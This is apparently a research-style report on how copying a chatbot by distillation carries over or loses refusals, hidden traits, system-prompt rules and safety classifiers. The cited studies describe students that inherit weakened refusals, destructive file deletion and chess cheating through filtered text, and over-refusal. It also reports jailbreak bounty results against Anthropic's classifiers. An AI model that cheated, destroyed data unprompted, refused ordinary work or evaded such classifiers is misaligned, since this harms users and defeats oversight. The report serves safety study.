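When models distilled from R1 do refuse, the refusal can be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, on some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning settled whether a Llama model distilled from R1 would refuse, and it found the same pattern in a Qwen model distilled from R1. This resembles the older finding about the first few tokens. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the decision formed more gradually over the course of the reasoning. It is unclear whether the distilled models' weakness came from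 R1 or from the way they were trained.

### When refusals stay in the data

Trained refusals can carry over to the copy. They seem to carry over best when the copier keeps clear refusals in the training data, mixes them with ordinary answers and does little training afterwards.

Refusals may survive the copying even if they make up only a modest share of the training examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues for the rule that a model trained on about 5% refusals will respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Refusals made up only 0.09% of the invented dataset of a million exchanges, but that was still 900 examples, and the number of refusals may matter more than their share.

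To repair the lost refusals, Rath added multiple-choice questions in which "unknown" was the right answer, each paired with a similar question that did have an answer. Even with the smallest amount, about 50 examples or 0.1% of the data, the student kept more of its refusals. It also became more likely to decline other questions. On one set of science questions, all of which had answers, it chose an added "Cannot be determined" option 16% of the time, up from 7% before training.

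Larger amounts of refusal data made over-refusal much worse. When Rath used refusals without the paired questions, at 1 to 7% of the data, students chose the option to decline on 63 to 95% of another set of science questions, up from 14% before training. They could still answer those questions when the option was missing, so they had learned to decline whenever they were offered the chance. The problem of refusing too much carries over to a chatbot, but the amount of refusal data that causes it may differ, because picking a letter is easier to learn than judging whether a request is harmful.

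*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that, in open conversation, training a model to refuse harmful prompts on one subject can make it refuse them on others. After Qwen3-8B was trained on its own refusals of harmful political prompts, its unsafe responses to other kinds of harmful prompt dropped from 26% to 0.1%. A copier who collected refusals on only some dangerous subjects might therefore end up with a smaller safety gap than the data would suggest. But the model also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive refusal, up from 2%. A company would struggle to sell a chatbot like that, which gives copiers another reason to delete refusals or keep only a few.

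Training a student model on its teacher's refusals can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three students safer by training them on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. All three became less safe, even though the teacher was safer than any of them, with unsafe responses to 3.1% of the test prompts.

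| Student | Unsafe before | After training on all of the teacher's responses | After training on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's small rise in the middle column could be chance, but the other two held up when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the style of the teacher's responses. By a rough automated count, 57% were simple refusals and 33% were "boundary" responses, which discussed the sensitive subject while staying safe. A small student that imitates boundary responses may learn to engage with the subject without learning where to stop. When the researchers kept only the simple refusals, two of the students ended up safer than they had started, and Gemma's safety declined less than it had with the full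 dataset. The smaller dataset also meant less training, so style may not fully explain the improvement. Still, a system that handles dangerous questions tactfully could be harder to copy safely than one that simply refuses.

The students in this experiment were trained only on responses to harmful prompts, and they also got worse at arithmetic. Llama's score on school maths problems fell from 70% to 63%, and removing the boundary responses did not restore it. A commercial copier would train its student mostly on ordinary work, with a few refusals, and could expect less damage of this kind. None of the studies here tests that case directly by training two students on the same commercial traffic, one with the refusals and one without.

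Even a student that learns to refuse may do so unreliably. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six students on refusals with written reasoning from seven teachers. A larger or safer teacher did not always produce a safer student. When they sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts that had first drawn an unsafe answer drew a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe responses also resembled the original student's output more than the safe ones did, judging by the student's token probabilities before and after training. The old behaviour persisted after training, and someone who repeats a harmful request often enough may still get an unsafe answer.

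Later training can weaken the refusals a copy has learned. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distilled safe behaviour into small student models by several methods, and at first the students complied with very few harmful prompts. After further fine-tuning, the rate of compliance rose from 1.8% to 15.8% for students of a teacher with conventional safety training, and from 0.3% to 15.5% for students that learned from fixed examples instead of having the teacher correct their own attempts. A copy trained on recorded outputs is much like the second group, and whoever made it is likely to keep training it for other purposes.

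## Which other traits of the original pass to the copy?

A copier can find and count the refusals in the training data, but other traits pass from the original to the copy even though no single training example shows them. If the original's harmless answers carry traces of its caution or recklessness, a copier who deletes every refusal may still end up with a copy whose safety depends on the original.

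### A love of owls, learned from numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and named the effect *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher model a system prompt about loving owls and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher but never saw the system prompt. When the researchers asked for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

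Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with a teacher that loved cats and 25,800 number sequences. A student trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had taken results like the 3% as a sign that LoRA itself causes the effect. But Feng and colleagues found strong transfer even when every weight could change, if they used 500,000 different sequences. Commercial copiers collect millions of exchanges, so a shortage of data is unlikely to prevent traits from passing to their models.

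The effect can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With that prompt, up to 98% of the student's answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves. Without a system prompt, 13% did, not much above the untrained model's 9%. An inherited trait might therefore go unnoticed in a copier's tests and appear once someone runs the copy with different instructions.

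### Does the copy need the same starting model?

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect subliminal learning when teacher and student start with the same weights. In simplified form, let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + d, where θ₀ is the shared starting point and d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Near θ₀, a small change u in the weights changes the outputs on the training prompts by about Ju, where J is a matrix of how strongly each output depends on each weight. The student's outputs therefore start out differing from the teacher's by about Jd. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

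u = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the step size. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

d · u = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

So the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change, and it points at least partly towards it whenever that change affects the outputs at all. The prompts don't need to be related to the trait.

The derivation covers a teacher whose trait is in its weights. A teacher that loves owls because of a system prompt has the same weights as the student before training, so the explanation must be a little different. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns an internal direction with roughly the same effect as the prompt.

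If the two models start with different weights, the argument no longer applies, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. Some later results agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then trained students on its answers to unrelated everyday instructions. A student built on the same Qwen base as its teacher improved from 27% to 60% at counting letters. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student whose teacher had no special training in counting.

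Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that traits can transfer without a shared start. They worked mostly with small models of 160 million weights and varied the starting weights, the order and source of the training data, the size and the architecture. Some transfer remained after every change, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Identical pairs had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text, but outside copiers seldom have access to those probabilities.

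Traits can also pass through ordinary prose, which can carry hints that any language model can pick up. Feng and colleagues describe experiments on "phantom transfer", in which a teacher model that favours, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions. Researchers remove every answer that mentions the country, but models trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even when they come from other model families. Follow-up work attributes this to faint traces of the preference in the text, which human readers and language models can often spot. This route probably matters more for commercial copying, because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build on their own base models. Most of what their copies inherit from Claude would therefore have to pass through Claude's choice of words.

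### Weakened refusals

Training a student model on harmless answers can weaken its refusals, regardless of who wrote the answers. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, asked how much more the student's refusals weaken when the teacher model's own refusals are weak.

While the teacher wrote, they pushed its activations h against v, the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones:

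h_new = h + αv

A more negative α made the teacher refuse less. At each setting, the teacher answered the same harmless prompts, drawn from a pool of 1,000, and a separate student was trained on each set of answers. Every student began as the same model as its teacher. The table shows how many of 100 harmful prompts each model complied with.

| Steering strength α | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
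|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| −0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| −0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| −0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| −0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues measure how much passes to the student by dividing its increase over the control student by the teacher's increase over the unsteered teacher. For Qwen at the strongest setting, this is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61, so the student took on about three-fifths of the teacher's increase. Llama's highest figure is 0.32. Llama students barely changed until their teacher complied with almost everything, while Qwen students got steadily worse.

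The control students trained on answers to the same prompts and hardly changed, so the extra compliance came from the steered teacher's text. But the experiment had no teacher steered in a random direction, so we can't tell whether the students learned weak refusals specifically or were affected by text that steering had disrupted more generally. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs in the safety test were degenerate, while none of Qwen's were.

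A model like DeepSeek's R1, which is less safe without its developer's external checks, might pass on that weakness even through harmless answers. König and colleagues tested only students that shared their teacher's base model, so it is unclear how much of the weakness would reach a copy built on a different base model.

### Unsafe habits that pass a keyword filter

An AI agent can do damage that nobody asked for. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied a tendency to delete files and accounts when a milder action would do.

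Dang and colleagues trained a teacher model on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, until it deleted things by habit. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. They threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "wipe" or "purge", and trained a student model on the rest. They then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

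The student's first real action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model before training. Some of this increase came from training on short plans, which taught students to act at once instead of investigating, rather than from the teacher's habit. A student whose teacher had learned only reversible actions still chose a destructive one first in 6.9% of trials. Dang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the agent could look around before acting and its actions took effect. In that test, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the student of the reversible-action teacher and 6.4% for the model before training.

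The size of the effect is very uncertain. In the first test, three training runs of the same experiment gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Transfer from a Llama teacher to a Qwen student was weaker. The student averaged 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the untrained Qwen, and one of the three runs scored below the untrained model.

More careful filtering didn't help. A language model checked the 1,200 plans for any hint of destruction and found only one to remove, and the students' average did not fall. The keyword filter may have contributed to the problem. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans but less than 1% of the control teachers' plans, so the tasks left in the data could have carried information about the teacher. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed between larger models whose plans mostly survived the filter.

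The student inherited a tendency to act destructively when instructions were unclear, a kind of change that a test of refusals would miss. When the prompt explicitly forbade destroying something, the student nearly always complied.

A tendency to cheat can pass to the copy in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the state of the board, and trained students on the teacher's number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. The students shared the teacher's base model and learned from its token probabilities, so someone copying a commercial chatbot from its text would probably see a weaker effect.

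### Behaviours that depend on a condition

Deleting things by default affects much of what an agent does. A refusal appears only when a request is harmful, and that may make it harder to pass on through harmless text. We can compare a teacher that has some trait with an otherwise identical teacher that lacks it. Over the recorded prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, the expected evidence of the trait in the text is

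S = Σᵢ Σ_y p₁(y | xᵢ) ln [p₁(y | xᵢ) / p₀(y | xᵢ)]

where p₁ is the probability of answer y from the teacher with the trait and p₀ the probability from the teacher without it. Suppose a general disposition adds just 0.001 to this sum per answer. A million answers then contain 1,000 units of evidence, which is plenty for training to pick up. But if the two teachers differ only on harmful requests and the copier sends none, p₁ equals p₀ for every recorded prompt, and S is zero.

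Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two kinds of trait directly. They trained teachers on questions from academic tests for the broad trait, and to refuse any request containing a secret trigger, such as a particular number, for the conditional one. Students then learned from 3,000 number sequences or 3,000 answers to everyday questions. Neither set contained triggered refusals.

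Students trained on the teachers' text did not learn the triggered refusals. The teachers refused almost every request containing the trigger, but these students refused only 1.7%, slightly less than the 2.2% for untrained models. Students that learned from the teachers' token probabilities refused 20% on average, and 85.5% in the most successful case.

The academic knowledge did pass through text, though less reliably than the paper's summary suggests. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a small Qwen student scored 56% after learning from the trained teacher's number sequences and 47% after learning from an ordinary teacher's. On GPQA, a harder science test, the scores were 29.8% and 28.3%, a difference of about three questions. Most of the results come from single training runs. Knowing science answers is also very different from having a careful character, so the study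 supports the general point about broad traits only by analogy.

Other evidence suggests that conditional behaviour can pass through text, given enough text. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned from its token probabilities on 90,000 number sequences answered such prompts in French 23.5% of the time, but never for men's names. In a related experiment with text alone, the student needed about 3.4 million training examples before it first answered in French. Its rate peaked at 17% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end. Teaching a model a conditional behaviour can therefore slightly change its output even when the condition is absent, so S is small but not zero. Copying campaigns do reach millions of exchanges, but this student also benefited from sharing its teacher's base model.

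Dang and colleagues also tested a conditional version of their deletion habit, in which the teacher was supposed to delete things only after a trigger phrase. Its students inherited none of the habit, but the teacher had learned the rule poorly, so there was less to inherit.

The harmful requests that prompt ordinary refusals have something in common that a language model can already recognise, unlike an artificial trigger such as an arbitrary number. A safe model's refusals might also come with a general carefulness that shows in its harmless answers. The results from König and colleagues fit this idea, since weak refusals passed to the student through harmless text, but their steering altered the teacher's activations on every prompt, not just harmful ones. None of these studies tested the opposite case, where a student that doesn't refuse learns from the harmless answers of a teacher that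 does.

### Can a well-behaved original pass on good character?

*Imprinting* provides the best evidence that a model's attitude to harm can pass to its copy. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, making one more willing to accept harm to people and the other more inclined to avoid it. Both versions and the unmodified model then answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the correct answers and used them to train students built on different base models.

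The students were tested on ManagerBench, in which a model acting as a manager must choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table gives the share of cases in which two of the students avoided the harm.

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28% | 45% | 52% |

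The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also did better than students that had received no distillation, but they more often gave up their goal when only property was at risk. Dang and colleagues saw more extreme overcaution. On tasks that called for deletion, students of their reversible-action teacher chose a reversible action in 83% of trials, up from 1% in the untrained model. These students may simply have imitated the teacher's reversible actions, which the filter had left in the data.

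In *Imprinting*, much of the transfer depended on a few ordinary words. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the two modified teachers would have chosen different words, such as "hold" or "outcome". Leaving those positions out of training cut the difference between the Granite students from 23 percentage points to under 10, and between the Qwen students from 28 to 20. Having another model rewrite all the answers did not remove the difference. Someone who paraphrases the original's answers before training a copy on them may therefore still pass on some of its character.

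It is much less clear whether this kind of caution would make a copy refuse harmful requests. The students showed no consistent differences on two refusal tests, and the researchers take this as a sign that imprinting does not change all safety behaviour equally. But the teachers barely differed on those tests either. On HarmBench, the harm-accepting teacher complied with 5.5% of harmful requests and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%, so the students had almost no difference to inherit. The teachers' results do show that a model can become much more careful about hurting people while pursuing a goal, without refusing more requests. A copy with this caution might cause fewer accidents as an agent but still help someone break into a company's computers.

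How much a student inherits also depends on which models are paired. When the researchers repeated the experiment with teachers based on Mistral-Small, the students differed less from one another, and the Granite students hardly differed at all. A commercial copy that learns from a dozen teachers would presumably get a diluted mixture of their traits. Later training by the copy's developer can also weaken inherited traits. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 66% of cases, more than any of the students in the table. The student of the unmodified teacher reached 73% after the same training, so some of the harm-accepting teacher's influence remained.

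## What becomes of the system prompt?

The owl-loving teacher got its preference from a system prompt, and its student picked up the preference without seeing the prompt. A copy can pick up the effects of safety instructions in a similar way, though this is easier to explain because the instructions change the visible content of the answers. The transfer depends on how often an instruction affects an answer and whether the prompt was in use when the copier recorded the answers.

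### Learning instructions without seeing them

Developers sometimes produce this effect on purpose. In *context distillation*, a model answers questions under a prompt, and a student model then trains on the answers with the prompt removed, until it behaves as if the prompt were still there. Amanda Askell and colleagues introduced the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) as a more efficient alternative to putting a long prompt before every question. Their prompt was 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many, but not all, of their tests. Snell, Klein and Zhong found in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) that a student can also learn abstract instructions and step-by-step reasoning this way.

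Someone who copies a chatbot does much the same thing, intentionally or not. The ideal student reproduces the frequencies in its records, so for a request x and an answer y it ends up with

p(y | x; θ) = M(y | s, x)

where M is the original's model, as before, and s is its system prompt. The prompt appears only on the teacher's side of that equation, so the ideal student answers without the prompt exactly as the original answers with it.

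*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) calls this form *off-policy* because the teacher writes the training answers. In the *on-policy* form, which an outside copier can seldom use, the student writes an answer without the prompt. The teacher, which has the prompt, then supplies its own probabilities for each token.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a prompt's effect a student model absorbs, using one prompt for medical exam questions and another for spotting harmful content such as hate speech. The table shows the share of correct answers for off-policy distillation, which is closer to copying.

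| Model | Task | No prompt | With prompt | Student, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical questions | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical questions | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Medical questions | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Spotting harmful content | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Spotting harmful content | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% |
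| Qwen2.5-7B | Spotting harmful content | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% |

In all six cases, the student did better without the prompt than the original model did with it. Some of that improvement probably came from training on thousands of answers to the same type of question. The on-policy students did even better in five of the six cases.

These results show that a prompt's effect can move into the weights almost completely, but the conditions were favourable. Every training question was one the prompt had been written for. The teacher and student started as identical models, which *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes as normal in context distillation. A commercial copier rarely has that arrangement. The training loss also used the teacher's token probabilities. Classifying hate speech is a different skill from refusing to write it, so the experiment doesn't directly measure whether a safety rule survives.

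### Rules that always apply and rules that seldom do

A real system prompt contains dozens of rules, and some affect far more answers than others. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer apps. The one in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has rules calling for a warm tone, brief answers and no use of the word "honestly", which apply to nearly every conversation. The one in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a rule about medicine doses that applies only when the user explicitly says the medicine is for a child and isn't a health professional asking for work. Claude is then to ask for the child's age and weight if the user has given neither.

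We can reuse the sum S to estimate how much evidence of a rule reaches the copier, this time comparing the original with the same model minus that rule. Only answers that the rule affects add to the sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tone rule adds 0.05 per answer, and a rule about users in distress adds 20 for each answer it affects, because it changes the whole response. In 100,000 ordinary chats, of which ten involve distress, the tone rule contributes 5,000 and the distress rule 200. In 100,000 coding requests, the tone rule still contributes 5,000 and the distress rule nothing. A rule that rarely applies can therefore leave strong evidence if the copier records the right conversations, but no amount of data on other subjects can replace them.

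The student might still get some of the benefit of a rule even if none of its training examples show the rule being applied. None of the 14 conversations in Askell and colleagues' prompt showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, yet the prompt improved scores on their harm tests, which they took as a sign of generalisation. A student that learns a considerate manner from thousands of ordinary answers might likewise treat a distressed user more gently, but it could not learn specifics from those answers, such as which helpline to recommend.

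According to the same published prompts, Anthropic may also send Claude reminders partway through a conversation, when a classifier fires or another condition is met, and in long conversations it can append one to the user's message. If a copier records only the user's own words and Claude's reply, the student is trained on the reply without any reminder that shaped it. These reminders are mostly for unusual situations, so a copier collecting coding data would record few of the replies they affect.

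### What the deployer can no longer edit

A deployer can change a rule in a system prompt by editing a sentence. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic directs users who need support with an eating disorder to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of NEDA, whose helpline has permanently closed. If the Alliance's helpline also closed, Anthropic could change the recommendation in its apps the same day, but a copy that had learned to recommend the Alliance would keep doing so.

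Editing the system prompt during copying can leave the student with both versions of a rule. If the copier recorded half of the relevant answers before the edit and half after, the ideal student would follow the old rule half the time.

The copy can also learn rules that make no sense outside the original's product. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic lets Claude explain that malicious code isn't permitted on claude.ai and suggest the thumbs-down button for sending feedback to Anthropic. A copy trained on such answers might usefully refuse to write malware, but also refer users to a feedback button that its own product doesn't have.

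The copy's developer can write a new system prompt, but the rule learned from the old one stays in the weights, and the new prompt has to work against it or alongside it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Returns* that adding a prompt can reduce accuracy even when it agrees with what the model has learned. They used on-policy distillation to train prompts and hints into student models, in 14 combinations of model and task, and then gave each student its original prompt back. In eight of the 14, the students became less accurate, and the prompt often changed correct answers to wrong ones.

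They attribute this to training that constrained only the answers the students gave without the prompt. Adding a penalty for differences between answers with and without the prompt reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations, by 7.2 percentage points on average. The tests measured accuracy on medical questions, harmful-content classification, games and mathematics, so the effect on refusals is unknown. Still, a developer who gives a copy the original's published prompt can't assume that the copy will follow it as the original does.

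### The app and the API

This assumes the prompt was in place when the copier collected the answers. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web, desktop and mobile apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, but updates to it do not apply to the API. API developers write their own prompt or send none. A copier who needs millions of answers has good reason to use the API, since it is built for requests from software.

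Anthropic tests its models with and without the app's system prompt, which shows what the prompt adds. The next table gives the share of safe responses from Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's September tests, which left out the classifiers and other production safeguards. In the long conversations, another Claude model played the user, and a conversation counted as safe only if the whole of it went well.

| Test | API, no system prompt | App, with system prompt |
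|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, all subjects | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Disordered eating, single requests | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single requests | 99.30% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversations | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety, long conversations | 84% | 100% |
| Election integrity, long conversations | 90% | 88% |

The system prompt cut unsafe responses to single requests across all subjects from about 5.3% to 0.5%, and raised refusals of harmless requests only from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the responses it marked as unsafe discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. The gain in long conversations about suicide and self-harm is large even allowing for the margins of error (14 points for the API and 7 for the app). The prompt made no clear difference on election integrity.

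A copier using the API would therefore lose much of the safe behaviour on some subjects and almost none on others, depending on how much of it was already in the original's weights. The same is true of milder traits. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing political views in 41.4% of cases through the API and 60.2% in the app, where the prompt asks for even-handedness. These models are all Anthropic's, and other developers may rely on their prompts more or less.

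Context distillation also applies to the copier's own prompt. If the copier instructs the original to show every step of its working, the copy learns to do so without the instruction. A copier using the API therefore decides which standing instructions end up in the copy, and has little commercial reason to include rules about eating disorders or self-harm.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its own system prompt, which Anthropic does not publish (Willison, 2026). Anthropic used that prompt when it tested the model behind Fable 5.1 on malicious coding requests, and the model refused about 90% of them. Because the prompt was present throughout the test, the result doesn't show how many of those requests the model would refuse without it.

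### A user in distress

A user might tell a chatbot that they have lost their job and can't see the point of anything, and ask it to finish a cover letter by tonight. In the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026, Anthropic instructs Claude that in such a case it "prioritizes their wellbeing over completing the task as asked". Anthropic's stated reason is that a fluent answer that stays on topic can still do harm.

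If the copier collects this exchange through the app, the recorded answer might respond to the person's state of mind first, offer to help them find support, and leave the letter for later. The record contains the user's message and this answer, but not the instruction. A student trained on enough such records would learn to respond to the person's state of mind first, with any system prompt or none. But most copiers want code and mathematics, and their data may contain no conversations like this one. A copier might also discard the answer because it leaves out the finished letter.

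Through the API, the original has only its training and whatever the copier's prompt contains. The training still helps, because Anthropic trains every Claude model to respond to distress with empathy and to suggest human support where appropriate. A distressed user who asks for a cover letter might get a good one with a kind sentence at the top. The difference between the API and the app grows as a conversation continues. At the rates Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1, about 40 of 100 long conversations about suicide and self-harm would include an inappropriate response if recorded through the API, compared with about six if recorded through the app. Anthropic designed the test conversations to be difficult, so everyday ones would probably go better on both. Moonshot, which forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, could have collected conversations of this kind without looking for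 them.

The prompt also tends to contain the newest fixes. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm helps people cope, although always in responses that discouraged it. An instruction added to the app's prompt partly fixed this. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) describes another line in the same prompt as a "hot fix", a quick correction for something that training had failed to remove. Anthropic's report on Fable 5 says that updates to the app's prompt in June largely dealt with that model's weaker handling of conversations about suicide and self-harm. Someone recording answers through the API would have missed both self-harm fixes and collected the behaviour they were meant to correct.

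## What becomes of the classifiers and monitors around the model?

A copy doesn't include the original's classifiers and monitors. The amount of protection lost depends on how many harmful requests the original model would have answered without them. The loss is smaller if the copy knows little about the blocked subjects because it never trained on the blocked answers.

### How a classifier decides

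A classifier is often a language model that its developer has retrained to give a score instead of an answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built two of these classifiers at Anthropic. They started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what it should block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and disguised versions, then trained both classifiers on the resulting examples.

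The input classifier scores the request once, but the output classifier updates its score after every token of the answer. It estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, with prizes of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent over 3,000 hours trying, but nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One apparent success was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

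That version blocked too many harmless requests for commercial use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more selective one. They tested it on disguised requests about chemical weapons that they had kept out of its training data. The model refused 14% of these requests on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers also increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%.

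The output classifier never saw the request, so it could miss answers that look innocent until you know the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the request and the answer together. This made the system harder to evade but took about 50% more compute, so they put a less compute-intensive filter in front of it.

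In the final version, that filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations the main model already produces. For a mid-sized open-weight model, a probe needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

It is awkward to train a probe to judge unfinished answers, because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment, after which one describes a school experiment and the other something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards fifty-fifty. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position t in the text a weight

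wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. A position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe can therefore give the harmless paragraph a low score at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer costs it a great deal.

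The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system alongside the live traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. That figure includes any justified refusals, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%.

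They also paid people to attack each version with eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
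|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost clearly fell, but the improvement in robustness is less clear because testers found few vulnerabilities. If the last system were no better than the first, testers making 198,000 attempts would still find one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal attacks on the third system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

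These counts are not miss rates either, since one vulnerability may let through any number of requests. The closest figure to a miss rate is from a test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, where roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe alone. Combining the probe with a small classifier did better. But the recorded attackers could not adapt to the probe, as real attackers would.

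Anthropic's newest models have classifiers for more than weapons. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, where criminals and hired testers do much the same things. It allows many low-risk dual uses but blocks a large fraction of them, and it tries not to block harmless work such as debugging.

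Some of this overblocking is deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Fable 5.1 also has a wide margin. According to its system card, its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

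### What the copy loses

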